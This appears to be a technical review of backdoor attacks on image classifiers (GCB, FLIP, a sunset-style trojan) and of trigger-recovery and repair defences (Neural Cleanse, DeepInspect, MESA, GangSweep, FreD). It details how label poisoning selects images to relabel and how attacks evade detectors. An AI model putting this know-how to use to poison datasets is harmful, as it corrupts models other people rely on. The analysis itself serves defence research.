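The conference text describes the discriminator as "guaranteeing" that the trigger occurs naturally in the data. The objective doesn't support so strong a claim, because only a small share of G's output has the trigger. If that share is 1% and none of the triggered images could occur in the real data, even the best discriminator raises the GAN part of the objective only about 0.007 above its minimum. A code that equals 1 only 1% of the time has an entropy of about 0.056 nats, so a perfectly recognisable trigger can lower G's objective by up to 0.056λ. If λ is large and no natural feature is equally easy to recognise, an unnatural trigger may therefore give G a lower objective than a natural one. This agrees with tests in the extended version, where a larger λ led to more visible artefacts and a wider gap between real and generated images.

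The claim about irrelevancy changes between the two versions. According to the conference text, the label condition forces the trigger to be independent of the features that distinguish the classes, but drawing the code independently of the label does not ensure this.

The extended version makes a weaker claim and adds a test, which trains a new model on the dataset with the trigger added to every image and the true labels kept. On CIFAR-10 this model's accuracy was 91.2%, against 93.9% for a model trained and tested on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 67.4% and 71.0%. When G had no label condition, accuracy fell to 14.3% on CIFAR-10 and 3.8% on CIFAR-100.

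The extended version concludes only that a model can still learn the classes from the altered images, and explicitly does not claim that trigger and class are independent. Even this weaker conclusion needs some care, because G receives the true label and could encode a clue to the class in the altered image. A model trained on these images would then use that clue as well as the photograph.

### Choosing the labels

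Once training is over, the attacker uses Q and G separately. Q ranks the real images by the score

$$s(x)=Q(c=1\mid x)-Q(c=0\mid x)$$

with the true label supplied as well. The annotator relabels the images with the highest scores and hands in the dataset. This works only if G's output resembles real images, since Q trained on generated ones.

According to the extended version, the feature was mostly a colour on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, sometimes combined with position or contrast. On MNIST, where the digits are grey, the feature was the thickness of the strokes. On CIFAR-10 images relabelled by colour, where a colour trigger would have interfered with the task, it was the border that some of the images have. The attacker does not pick the feature, and different training settings can produce different ones.

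At a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, the attacker falsifies about 225 labels under either of the paper's two definitions of the rate. The introduction gives the rate per source class. CIFAR-10 has 45,000 training images outside the target class, so 0.5% is 225 labels, or 25 from each of the nine other classes. The method section defines the rate as a share of the whole training set, which makes 250 images. If the feature is equally common in all classes, about 25 of those images already belong to the target class and keep their label, which leaves about 225 to falsify.

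These false labels join 5,000 correct ones in the target class, so an inspector would have to look at more than 20 images labelled "cat", on average, to find one that is not a cat. The same 0.5% rate is much easier to notice on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 training images. About 248 false ones join them and make up a third of the class, so anyone who scrolled through it would see that something was wrong. At 1%, the rate that Xu and colleagues use by default, false ones make up nearly half of the class.

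### Adding the trigger

At test time, the attacker runs an image through G with c = 1 and submits the result to the victim's model. The attack should work if the model has learned the backdoor and G's images resemble the ones with false labels. Let δ be the share of new, naturally occurring images with the feature that the model fails to assign to the target class. Let ε be the total variation distance between those images and the ones G makes, which is the largest difference in probability that the two groups can have for any set of images. Then

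$$\text{ASR}\ge 1-\delta-\varepsilon$$

The model assigns at least a fraction 1 − δ of natural images with the feature to the target class. Switching to G's images lowers that fraction by at most the distance ε, so the attack succeeds at least 1 − δ − ε of the time. If the model misses 3% of the natural images (δ = 0.03) and the distance is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time.

The attack can still succeed when the distance is large, but the bound then guarantees little. With ε = 0.7, it would guarantee a success rate of only 27%, though the true rate could still be 100%. This matters for GCB because Xu and colleagues describe the relation between the two groups of images in two incompatible ways. To explain the attack, they write that the triggered images correspond exactly to the relabelled ones, but they explain the failure of defences by saying that the training and test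 triggers are different.

The second account fits the evidence better. Real images have the feature to varying degrees, while G can apply it at full strength. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate on test images reached nearly 100% after four passes through the training data, compared with eleven for BadNets. But the model was slower to learn the false labels on the training images. Turner and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained with a faint trigger and tested with a strong one. So GCB probably succeeds in part because G's images differ from the relabelled ones, and the bound is a poor guide to how well the attack works.

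### Results on classifiers

The extended version reports these results at the default poison rate of 1%, for a common medium-sized network:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 96.7% |
| GTSRB | 95.9% | 96.0% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Xu and colleagues report a success rate above 90% and a drop in clean accuracy of less than one point. The earlier clean-image attacks failed on Tiny-ImageNet, GTSRB and, surprisingly for such an easy dataset, MNIST. Xu and colleagues suggest that grey digits on a plain background have too few features to form a trigger like FLIP's wave pattern.

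The attack success rate for CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.5% is 97.9% in the paper's introduction but 100% in a later table. The two ways of counting the poison rate can't explain the difference, because the success rate in the same table is 98.5% at a poison rate of 0.1%, with a fifth as many labels. The lower figure may come from a separate or earlier run, but the paper includes no explanation. The gap is too small to affect the conclusion. An independent replication would still be welcome, partly because the corner patch worked so much less well for Dey and Islam than in FLIP's original tests. No replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

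GCB's attacker does not need to know what kind of network the victim will train. Xu and colleagues tried four designs, and the attack's success rate exceeded 90% with each of them on every dataset they tested. This makes sense, since C-InfoGAN does not use a stand-in for the victim's model.

Xu and colleagues say that FLIP, by contrast, requires the attacker to guess the victim's network design. In the extended version, FLIP's success rate was 86.3% when the victim's network resembled the attacker's and as low as 4.9% when it did not. Dey and Islam disagree, citing the original FLIP paper as having shown that the designs need not match. Their own runs used the same design for attacker and victim, so they don't test this claim. The two groups may also be describing different attacks, since Xu and colleagues had FLIP attack from every class at once, which is harder than making a model misclassify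 only trucks as deer.

In another test, the annotator could see only 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, and falsified labels only among those. GCB still succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, where it lowered clean accuracy by 0.15 points, and 68.2% of the time on CIFAR-100. FLIP's success rates were 20.4% and 1.3%. This is perhaps the most worrying result in the paper, because large datasets usually have many annotators, each of whom sees only part of the data.

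### What each part of the objective adds

Xu and colleagues also ran the attack with one part of the objective missing at a time. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Version | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-100, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full C-InfoGAN | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 45.9% |
| No label condition | 98.9% | 93.1% | 85.3% | 34.6% |
| No information loss | 42.9% | 11.4% | 2.87% | 1.34% |
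| No GAN loss | 8.97% | 4.14% | 1.90% | 0.45% |

A poisoning rate of 0.1% means about 45 false labels. That is enough for the attack to work on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the full attack fails more than half the time, so the paper's remark that GCB works at rates as low as 0.1% does not hold for every dataset.

Without the GAN loss, only a limit on how much each pixel may change keeps G's images close to real ones. G then finds tiny perturbations that are in effect adversarial examples against Q. Real images do not contain such perturbations, so the images picked by Q's ranking have nothing useful in common, and the victim learns no backdoor.

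The row without the information loss tests a trigger chosen by hand, because without that term the code has no meaning and Q cannot rank anything. Xu and colleagues relabelled the darkest 1% of the images and trained a GAN to make other images look like those. The result was poor, and they conclude that manually designed triggers are ineffective, but they tried only one. Someone who searched the dataset for a more distinctive feature might do better.

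Removing the label condition lowers ASR the least, but ASR does not capture all the damage. In the extended version, G without a label tended to collapse, turning many different photographs into variations on one pattern that resembled a single class. The victim's model assigned these images to the target class, so they count as successes in the table, even though a person would no longer recognise the original objects.

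### Beyond single labels

In multi-label classification, CIB succeeds more often than GCB but does more damage. Xu and colleagues compared them at a poison rate of 5% on VOC07 and VOC12, two datasets of everyday scenes. Mean average precision, the usual measure of accuracy for such tasks, runs from 0 to 100.

| Dataset and attack | Attack success rate | Mean average precision | Precision for the source class |
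|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07, CIB | 87.5% | 91.8 | 74.8 |
| VOC07, GCB | 67.5% | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| VOC12, CIB | 85.2% | 91.3 | 72.6 |
| VOC12, GCB | 70.1% | 93.7 | 93.4 |

CIB takes all its false labels from one source class, so the harm is concentrated there, as with FLIP. GCB spreads them over everything that has the feature. CIB's success rate is higher on average here, so an attacker who cares only about success would choose it. However, that rate varied a lot with the choice of source class, with a standard deviation of 14 points on VOC07.

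GCB can also attack models that do not classify whole images. It was tested on estimating an image's hue, saturation and brightness, and on segmentation, which labels every pixel. Success is measured by the error between the model's output on triggered images and the output the attacker wants. At a poison rate of 1%, this error fell from 0.296 to 0.029 in the colour task and from 1.207 to 0.303 in segmentation. The error on clean images rose by about 10% in the colour task, from 0.0128 to 0.0141, and by 1.4% in segmentation. Xu and colleagues present these as the first clean-image backdoors for either kind of task.

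### What the attacker needs at test time

GCB's trigger is a change to the whole picture, so the attacker has to pass the entire image through G before the victim's model receives it. This limits the attack to settings where the attacker controls a digital file, such as a photo upload. In BadNets, the attacker could trigger the backdoor by sticking a Post-it on a stop sign. GCB couldn't attack a car's camera this way unless someone found a way to reproduce G's changes with paint or lighting.

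The attacker must also give G the true class of the image. This is trivial for a single photograph, but for thousands the attacker needs helpers or a classifier, and some labels will be wrong. G would then receive, for example, a horse labelled "frog", a combination absent from its training data. The attacker could instead train G without labels, which worked fairly well in the ablation but often ruined the image.

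An attacker who can rewrite a whole image before the model sees it could instead use an adversarial perturbation, which is simpler and can fool a model that nobody has poisoned. GCB's advantages are that it needs neither access to the victim's model nor a substitute for it, and that its trigger survives image processing. On CIFAR-10, the success rate stayed at 100% after the triggered images were compressed as JPEGs, and fell only to 98.4% after their colours were shifted, the obvious defence against a colour trigger. The same processing lowered accuracy on clean images by at least eight points, so an owner who used it would lose accuracy and barely weaken the attack.

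It is harder to tell whether a defender could spot the triggered images. They score close to clean photographs on standard measures of image quality. The extended version also plots the features of triggered and clean images in two dimensions, but its plots seem to conflict. One plot, meant to explain the high success rate, shows the triggered images far from the clean ones, while another, meant to explain why detectors would miss them, shows the two groups overlapping. The extended version adds that this overlap does not guarantee that the images will evade detectors in general.

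### Defences that look for a trigger

Older defences had little effect. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a small trigger for each class and flags the model if one class's trigger is unusually small. Its scores for models attacked with GCB stayed below the alarm threshold and resembled those for clean models. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Neural Cleanse looking for a fixed patch, whereas GCB changes the whole image in a way that depends on its content. Fine-Pruning, which removes selected neurons from the trained network, left the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 unchanged.

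They then tried nine more recent defences on CIFAR-10. Six of them left GCB's success rate at 100%. The table gives its success rates against the other three and the average over all nine.

| Attack | MSPC | ReBack | PIPD | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.3% | 4.3% | 0.5% | 11.0% |
| FLIP | 17.2% | 39.7% | 66.9% | 53.2% |
| GCB | 23.9% | 71.6% | 87.7% | 87.0% |

MSPC scales an image's pixel values and looks for training images whose predicted class stays unusually stable. It was the only one of the nine defenses that Xu and colleagues count as effective, and it barely affected clean accuracy, which stayed at 91.5%. An owner who used it would be fairly safe, though the attack still succeeded 23.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues say that ReBack and PIPD reduced the success rate only slightly. This is fair for PIPD, but ReBack cut the rate by 28 points.

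The extended version adds defences that require some trusted data, and these results are much less favourable to the attacker. With 2,500 clean, correctly labelled images, 5% of the training set, the fine-tuning method FT-SAM reduced GCB's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 1.8%, with clean accuracy at 92.7%. SAU reduced the success rate to 5.4%, though four of the seven defences in this group left it at 78% or more. But an owner needs only one defence that works, and can label 2,500 small images in-house without much difficulty. The conference text does not include these tests, so its claim that GCB resists most defences applies mainly to owners with no labels they can trust.

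### Defences that look for wrong labels

Since GCB changes only labels, methods for training on mislabelled data are a natural defence. Xu and colleagues tested five of them. GCB's success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at 100% against all five, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 96.7% to between 78.2% and 93.9%. They think GCB probably withstands these methods because they are designed for random mistakes, whereas GCB's false labels follow a pattern that a model can learn. FLIP, combined with an optimised trigger, did much worse, and one of the five methods cut its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 78.2% to 9.4%.

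Xu and colleagues give a similar reason for the failure of CleanLab, a popular tool that flags an example when a model has little confidence in its label. A model trained on the poisoned data has learned the backdoor, so it assigns high probability to the label "cat" for an oddly coloured horse, and CleanLab does not flag the image. Their evidence is a plot of the model's confidence in the poisoned labels. They do not report deleting the images that CleanLab flags and retraining the model, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor would survive.

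The explanation also depends on where the confidence comes from. Dey and Islam argue that a model trained on false labels is poorly suited to finding them, and they tested this on FLIP. Their check compares each image's label with the labels of the images most similar to it, and it is scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On false labels meant to make a model classify dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 when it used the poisoned model's own features to measure similarity. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without those labels.

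A method can rank the false labels well and still leave the retrained model open to attack. In the same tests, the method behind CleanLab ranked the false labels better than an audit based on class averages did for two of four class pairs. For dogs and cats, however, the model retrained after CleanLab's deletions had 2.6 times the attack success rate of the model retrained after the audit's. The audit removed the backdoor completely for trucks and deer, but left about a quarter of it for the other three pairs. It was also the first method to fail when the attacker knew about it and chose the labels accordingly.

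Dey and Islam used FLIP's labels, not GCB's, but there is some reason to expect such an audit to work well against GCB. Q picks images for their colour or a similar feature, not because they resemble the target class. A network that has never been trained on the false labels should still represent an oddly coloured horse much like other horses, nearly all of which are labelled "horse". Two results on CIFAR-100 in the extended version support this. DBD, which first learns features without using labels, cut GCB's success rate to 1.3%, though clean accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62.1%. A defence that relies on CLIP, a network pre-trained on other images and their captions, cut the success rate to zero and kept clean accuracy at 68.6%. An attacker who expected such an audit could relabel only images that already look a little like the target class, but would have fewer to choose from, and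 the poisoned model might lose accuracy on the images where the classes are hardest to tell apart.

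## DeepInspect, MESA and GangSweep: recovering triggers with a generator

Audits that look for false labels, like the ones Dey and Islam tested, need the training data. Someone who downloads a trained model usually has only the model and perhaps a few clean images. Trigger recovery can work with just these, because it reconstructs the trigger from the model itself. The model's owner can then use the trigger to remove the backdoor.

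### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the basic method, which does not use a generator. Wang and colleagues reasoned that it takes a large change to make a clean model classify any image as, say, a stop sign, but a change no larger than the attacker's trigger to make a backdoored model do so.

The method searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. For each pixel, the mask holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the image x:

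$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

For a suspected target class t, the best pattern and mask solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here f is the inspected model, and the loss ℓ is low when f assigns the altered images to t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers. The same pattern and mask must work on all the clean images. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images are classified as t.

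They run this search for every class and then check whether one mask is unusually small. Suppose a model has seven classes, with masks of size 15, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 20. Multiplying 20 by 1.4826 gives about 29.7, an estimate of the standard deviation that a single outlier cannot distort much. The smallest mask lies 85 below the median, so its anomaly index is 85/29.7, or about 2.9. Neural Cleanse flags small masks with an index above 2.

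All six backdoored models in the tests scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. In one face recognition model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse flagged the right class but also 23 others that had no backdoor. On models poisoned as in BadNets, the recovered triggers were in the right place but somewhat too small, with a mask size of 12 for a 16-pixel trigger on MNIST. Two other face models came from the Trojan Attack, which uses a trigger designed to activate particular neurons. For these, the recovered triggers were six to eleven times smaller than the real ones and were elsewhere in the image.

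To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues added the recovered trigger to some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the model on them for one more pass. The real trigger's attack success rate fell from at least 97% to 6.7% or less in all six models. Further training on clean images without the trigger left the rate above 93% in the four BadNets models.

The searches are slow because each class needs its own. Searching the face model took 5.2 hours, and the largest models could take up to 17 days. Stopping most searches early cut the face model's time to 1.3 hours. Each search also returns only one trigger. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all for the same class, one round of recovery and repair removed only one of them. Three rounds brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%.

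A generator can help with both problems. If it receives the class as an input, it can learn triggers for all classes in a single training run, and if it receives a random latent vector, it can produce many triggers for one class.

### DeepInspect's substitute images and trigger generator

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019; a different group from InfoGAN's) uses a conditional generator to recover triggers for all classes at once. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it needs no clean images. The defender knows only the input size, the number of classes and the model's confidence scores.

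The first step is therefore model inversion, which makes substitute images from the model itself. For each class t, the defender changes the pixels of an image x to minimise

$$c(x) = 1 - f_t(x) + \text{AuxInfo}(x)$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class t. The last term is optional and can hold other constraints on the image. Chen and colleagues adjust the pixels directly, whereas the later method FreD inverts the model through a GAN.

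In the second step, a generator G receives a random vector z and a class t, and produces a trigger G(z,t) to add to the substitute images. The inspected model takes the place of the discriminator D, and its parameters stay fixed. G's loss has three parts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log D_t(x+G(z,t))\big] + \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[(D_{\text{prob}}(x+G(z,t))-1)^2\big] + \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\|G(z,t)\|_1-\theta)\big]$$

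The first part is low when the model assigns the altered image to class t. It is about 0.05 if the model gives t a probability of 95%, and about 2.3 if the probability is 10%. The third part penalises only the amount by which a trigger's size exceeds a threshold θ. With θ = 20, the penalty is 30 for a trigger of size 50 and zero for a trigger of size 15. Chen and colleagues choose the weights γ₁ and γ₂ so that the triggers succeed at least 95% of the time.

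The middle part is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues say it keeps D from distinguishing the altered image from the original, but D is a classifier that was never trained to tell real images from artificial ones, and it does not change in response to G. DeepInspect therefore uses the conditional generator from GANs but does not train two networks against each other.

The third step is an outlier test similar to Neural Cleanse's. It considers only the classes whose triggers are smaller than the median and flags those more than two estimated standard deviations below it. Chen and colleagues describe this cutoff as a significance level of 0.05, but that is not a reliable false-alarm rate for a whole model. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, as the test assumes, it would flag about 2.3% of clean classes, or about 60 of the 2,622 classes in a clean face model. None of the clean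 models in the paper had a trigger small enough to be flagged, so their trigger sizes must follow some other distribution.

### What DeepInspect found, and how fast

Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on two backdoored BadNets models, for MNIST and GTSRB, and three from the Trojan Attack. For the three with large images, training a generator at full size took too much computation and was too unstable, so G worked in the smaller space of an autoencoder trained on the substitute images. DeepInspect flagged all five backdoored models and none of the clean ones. Five is a small sample, though, and a method that misses 40% of backdoors would still catch all five about 8% of the time.

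The next table gives the deviation factor (DeepInspect's version of the anomaly index) and the attack success rates before and after repair. DeepInspect repairs models the way Neural Cleanse does, but with substitute images and generated triggers. The last column comes from Wang and colleagues' own tests, which used comparable models and real clean images.

| Model | Deviation factor | ASR before repair | ASR after DeepInspect | ASR after Neural Cleanse |
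|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.59 | 100% | 7.4% | 0.57% |
| GTSRB | 3.15 | 98.9% | 8.8% | 0.14% |
| ResNet-18, 1,000 classes | 3.82 | 98.3% | 9.4% | – |
| Faces, square trigger | 6.91 | 99.9% | 9.7% | 3.7% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 6.68 | 97.4% | 8.9% | 0% |

DeepInspect's repair changed clean accuracy by no more than one percentage point. With clean data in place of the substitute images, the attack success rate fell to about 3%, so some of the attack success that remained after repair with the substitute images comes from the images themselves.

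DeepInspect detected triggers better than Neural Cleanse in direct comparisons. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse missed square triggers with sides of 2, 12 and 16 pixels, while DeepInspect missed none. But Chen and colleagues had given Neural Cleanse the substitute images, and it was designed for clean ones. Using real images from the same dataset, Wang and colleagues had detected triggers up to about 14 pixels wide. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods perform about equally when clean data are available, so DeepInspect's main advantage is that it doesn't need them.

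A second comparison used a trigger that sends each image to a random class from a chosen set. With three or five of MNIST's ten classes in the set, DeepInspect detected the backdoor and Neural Cleanse did not. With seven, both failed, since a test that looks for a few unusually small triggers can hardly succeed when most classes have one.

Whether DeepInspect is faster than Neural Cleanse depends on the number of classes. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times as fast on MNIST and 1.2 times as fast on GTSRB, which has 43 classes. DeepInspect was 5.3 times as fast on the model with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times as fast on the face models, including the time for model inversion and for training the autoencoder. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they used Neural Cleanse's early stopping. If they did not, that would account for a large part of these gaps.

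The DeepInspect paper also calls its method "black-box" and says it would work through a paid service that returns only confidence scores. But model inversion and generator training both use gradients, which such a service does not provide. A customer could estimate the gradients from many slightly different queries, but the timings do not include this extra work. The repair changes the model's parameters, so only someone who holds the model can carry it out.

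### Why one trigger becomes many

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, asked why repairing a model with a recovered trigger sometimes fails. They planted a single 3×3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 model and ran the recovery search from different starting points. The recovered triggers formed a continuous range of patterns, many with a higher attack success rate than the original.

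A network generalises from a trigger as it does from the rest of its training data, so it also learns to respond to related patterns. One model trained with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to patterns in between. If the owner retrains this model on one of these patterns, the others may still work, including the attacker's.

Qiao and colleagues' max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA) is a generative model that tries to cover the whole range of working triggers. It is not a standard GAN, because a GAN learns from real examples and the defender has no examples of working triggers. Even the attacker knows only one. But the defender can test a candidate trigger u by putting it on clean images and measuring its success rate, F(u).

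### A staircase of generators

MESA uses these tests to model a distribution of triggers. It trains several generators, each with its own success threshold, and each generator should sample evenly from all triggers that exceed its threshold.

Suppose a trigger is a single pixel with a brightness from 0 to 100. Triggers between 40 and 100 succeed more than a third of the time, and those between 60 and 90 succeed more than two-thirds of the time. The first generator spreads its output evenly over a range of 60 units and the second over a range of 30, so their densities are 1/60 and 1/30. Multiplying each density by the width of its range gives a step of height 1. No trigger passes the third threshold, 100%, so it adds no step. A brightness of 45 is within one step and a brightness of 75 is within two. Dividing these counts by three, the number of thresholds, gives estimated success rates of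 1/3 and 2/3. With N thresholds, the estimate is off by less than 1/N if every generator spreads its output evenly over exactly the triggers that pass its threshold.

Each generator $G_i$ minimises

$$L_i = \max\big(0,\;\beta_i - F(G_i(z))\big) - \alpha\,\hat I\big(G_i(z);z\big)$$

The first term penalises triggers whose success rate is below the threshold $\beta_i$. Training uses the model's probability for the target class in place of the success rate, because the probability has a usable gradient. The second term encourages varied triggers and guards against mode collapse by rewarding Î, a separate statistics network's estimate of the mutual information between the latent vector and the trigger.

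Qiao and colleagues treat this mutual information as equal to the entropy of the generator's output. That holds for discrete outputs, but for continuous ones the true mutual information is infinite, so the estimate is better understood as a practical measure of spread. Their tests show that it works as one, since the triggers clustered around a few points at α = 0 and spread so widely at α = 10 that many no longer worked. Qiao and colleagues used α = 0.1.

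The practical version is also simpler than the theory. It uses three thresholds (50%, 80% and 90%) and either picks one generator or mixes all three equally, without the weights from the staircase argument. The defender then repairs the model by adding generated triggers to about 1% of the clean images and retraining with correct labels.

### Retraining on many triggers or on one

Qiao and colleagues tested MESA on CIFAR-10 with 51 black-and-white trigger patterns of three by three pixels. These represent all 512 possible patterns, counting rotations, reflections and colour inversions of a pattern as the same. MESA found the target class easily, since its triggers succeeded more than 94% of the time for that class and less than 6% of the time for any other.

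Before repair, the original triggers had an average attack success rate of 98.7%. After retraining with the 90% generator, the average was 3.4% and the worst case was 5.9%. Retraining on the original trigger, which a real defender could not do, gave an average of 2.4%. When Qiao and colleagues retrained on one recovered trigger instead, the success rate ended anywhere from 2.4% to 51.4%, depending on the pattern and the run.

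This shows that a single recovered trigger can be a poor basis for repair, but it is less clear that a generator is needed. According to the appendix, retraining with just ten triggers from the equal mix of three generators kept the success rate below 9.1% in every case. The search without a generator also produced ten triggers per model, but each repair used only one of them. Using all ten together would have shown how much of the improvement comes from the generator and how much from having several triggers. Wang and colleagues' test with nine squares suggests that repeated rounds of the simpler method can be quite effective.

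MESA also requires the approximate size of the trigger, and in these tests it had the exact size. Qiao and colleagues suggest adding a transparency value for each pixel, so that the generator could learn triggers of any shape up to a maximum size, but they leave this to future work.

### GangSweep's two statistics

Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *GangSweep*, give the generator a clean image x instead of a random vector. It returns a perturbation G(x), which can differ from image to image. For each possible target class t, a generator learns to minimise

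$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|G(x)\|_2 + \alpha\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} f_i(x+G(x)) - f_t(x+G(x)),\;0\Big)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive while the model f gives some other class a higher probability than t, and zero once t is the most probable class. The weight α switches between 2 and ½ during training, depending on which term is larger. Zhu and colleagues call this a GAN, but as in DeepInspect, the inspected model replaces the discriminator and stays fixed.

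In one test on MNIST, a trigger in the corner made a model classify any digit as an 8. The perturbations that turned a 2 and a 6 into an 8 were nearly identical and resembled the trigger, while those that turned them into a 0, a class without a backdoor, looked very different. The loss has no term that makes the perturbations the same across images, so their similarity is evidence of a backdoor.

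Zhu and colleagues measure this in the model's feature space with two statistics, and report that backdoor perturbations have a low shifting variance and a large shifting distance, meaning that a trigger moves different images far and in roughly the same way. If a model described each image by two features, a trigger might shift three images by (9, 1), (10, 0) and (9, −1), which are long and nearly identical shifts, while ordinary adversarial perturbations might produce shorter shifts in different directions, such as (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−2, −2). An outlier test on these statistics does not depend directly on how many pixels the trigger covers, a dependence that caused Neural Cleanse trouble with large triggers.

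GangSweep needs a small set of clean images but no training data. Zhu and colleagues report that it detected and removed the triggers for every combination of number, pattern and size that they tried, across three attacks and five datasets. In one of these attacks, the trigger is not visible in the poisoned training images and appears only at test time. When a model had triggers in both bottom corners, GangSweep recovered both, while Neural Cleanse recovered only the one on the right.

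GangSweep also makes a less informative comparison, between its own perturbations and those from three standard methods for generating adversarial examples. The perturbations from the standard methods looked like random noise, and the paper describes these methods as the ones that Neural Cleanse uses. But they compute a separate perturbation for each image, while Neural Cleanse requires a single pattern to work on all images, so the noise is weak evidence about Neural Cleanse.

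### A sunset as the trigger

All these methods look for a small change, and most of the attacks in their tests used a fixed patch. An attacker can use a style as the trigger instead. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a GAN to make any photograph look as if it were taken at sunset.

They train a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two sets of images without matched pairs. One generator, $G_{AB}$, turns ordinary images into sunset images, and another, $G_{BA}$, turns them back. Each set has its own discriminator. The two GAN losses alone would let $G_{AB}$ replace a cat with some unrelated sunset, so a third loss requires that a round trip return the original:

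$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_a\|G_{BA}(G_{AB}(a))-a\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_b\|G_{AB}(G_{BA}(b))-b\|_1$$

This loss has a weight of 10. A fourth loss, with a weight of 1, discourages the generators from changing images that already have the right style. Training used 250 sunset photographs and took about five hours.

The attacker runs some training images (about 2% of the training set for CIFAR-10) through $G_{AB}$ and gives them the target label. A model trained on these may learn a cruder rule. In one case, a purplish colour filter was enough to activate the backdoor, and a scanner called ABS found it. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a detoxification step. They find the neurons that respond most to the trigger, generate images that excite those neurons through simple features, and retrain the model on these images with correct labels. After several rounds, the simple features no longer activate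 the backdoor. ABS detected the backdoor in five of nine models before detoxification and in none after it.

The first round of poisoning gave attack success rates between 85% and 99.9%, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Neural Cleanse detected none of the nine models, because their anomaly indices ranged from 1.31 to 1.92, below the cutoff of 2. Cheng and colleagues explain that the sunset style changes the whole image, so the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovers for the target class is about as large as the patterns for the other classes.

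Detoxification requires control over the training process, which an attacker who only poisons data does not have. But such an attacker may not need detoxification, since GCB also stayed below Neural Cleanse's threshold by changing only labels.

Cheng and colleagues did not test the three generator-based methods, but the methods' designs suggest how they would perform. A sunset style brightens some parts of a picture and darkens others, depending on what is there. DeepInspect's generator cannot reproduce such a change because it never receives the image to which the trigger is added, and MESA's generator produces only small patches. GangSweep's generator does receive the image and could in principle learn a style. However, its loss favours small perturbations, so it is unlikely to learn the sunset style if a smaller change also makes the model predict the target class.

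### Separating the trigger from the class

In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that earlier methods assume a small, single trigger that does not overlap with the features of the classes, and that newer attacks break these assumptions on purpose. In their tests on faces, Neural Cleanse tended to generate the target person's face instead of the trigger. This can happen because a search for anything that makes the model predict "Hugh Jackman" can succeed by finding Hugh Jackman's features. It does not always happen, since Wang and colleagues had recovered a corner trigger in the right place on PubFig, a face dataset that Sun and colleagues also use.

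Isolate Trigger tries to avoid the target class's features by pushing an image away from its own class rather than toward any particular class. It does this by training a generator to strengthen the image's own class and then subtracting the result. If the model has a backdoor, the label should change after unusually few rounds, and the new label indicates the target class. The method doesn't have to search each class in turn, so it saves more time as the number of classes grows. A second step compares the inspected model with a small model trained on clean images to separate the regions that respond to the trigger from those that respond to ordinary features.

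Sun and colleagues report that none of six attacks evaded their method on MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig, even when the attacks were combined. The attacks include multiple triggers, a wave pattern and triggers that overlap with class features, which make a harder test than the white squares in most of the earlier tests. But none of the attacks uses a GAN to change an image's style, so the results don't show whether the method would detect the sunset trigger.

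## FreD: rebuilding clean data from a backdoored model

Neural Cleanse and MESA use clean images to recover a trigger and to retrain the model. Someone who downloads a trained model often has no such images, because publishers tend to keep their training data private. DeepInspect made substitute images from the model itself, but those images repaired models less well than clean ones did. FreD (short for "in-distribution-data-free defense") makes better substitutes by running model inversion through a GAN.

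### Removal as a minimax problem

FreD only supplies images, and a separate method uses them to repair the model. In most of its tests, that method is I-BAU. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, designed I-BAU to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The $x_i$ are clean images with labels $y_i$, and δ is a perturbation no larger than C. The inner part finds the δ that raises the loss L the most, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ until the model still gives the right labels. The same δ is added to every image, as a trigger would be. The formula contains no target class, so the defender does not have to search the classes one by one.

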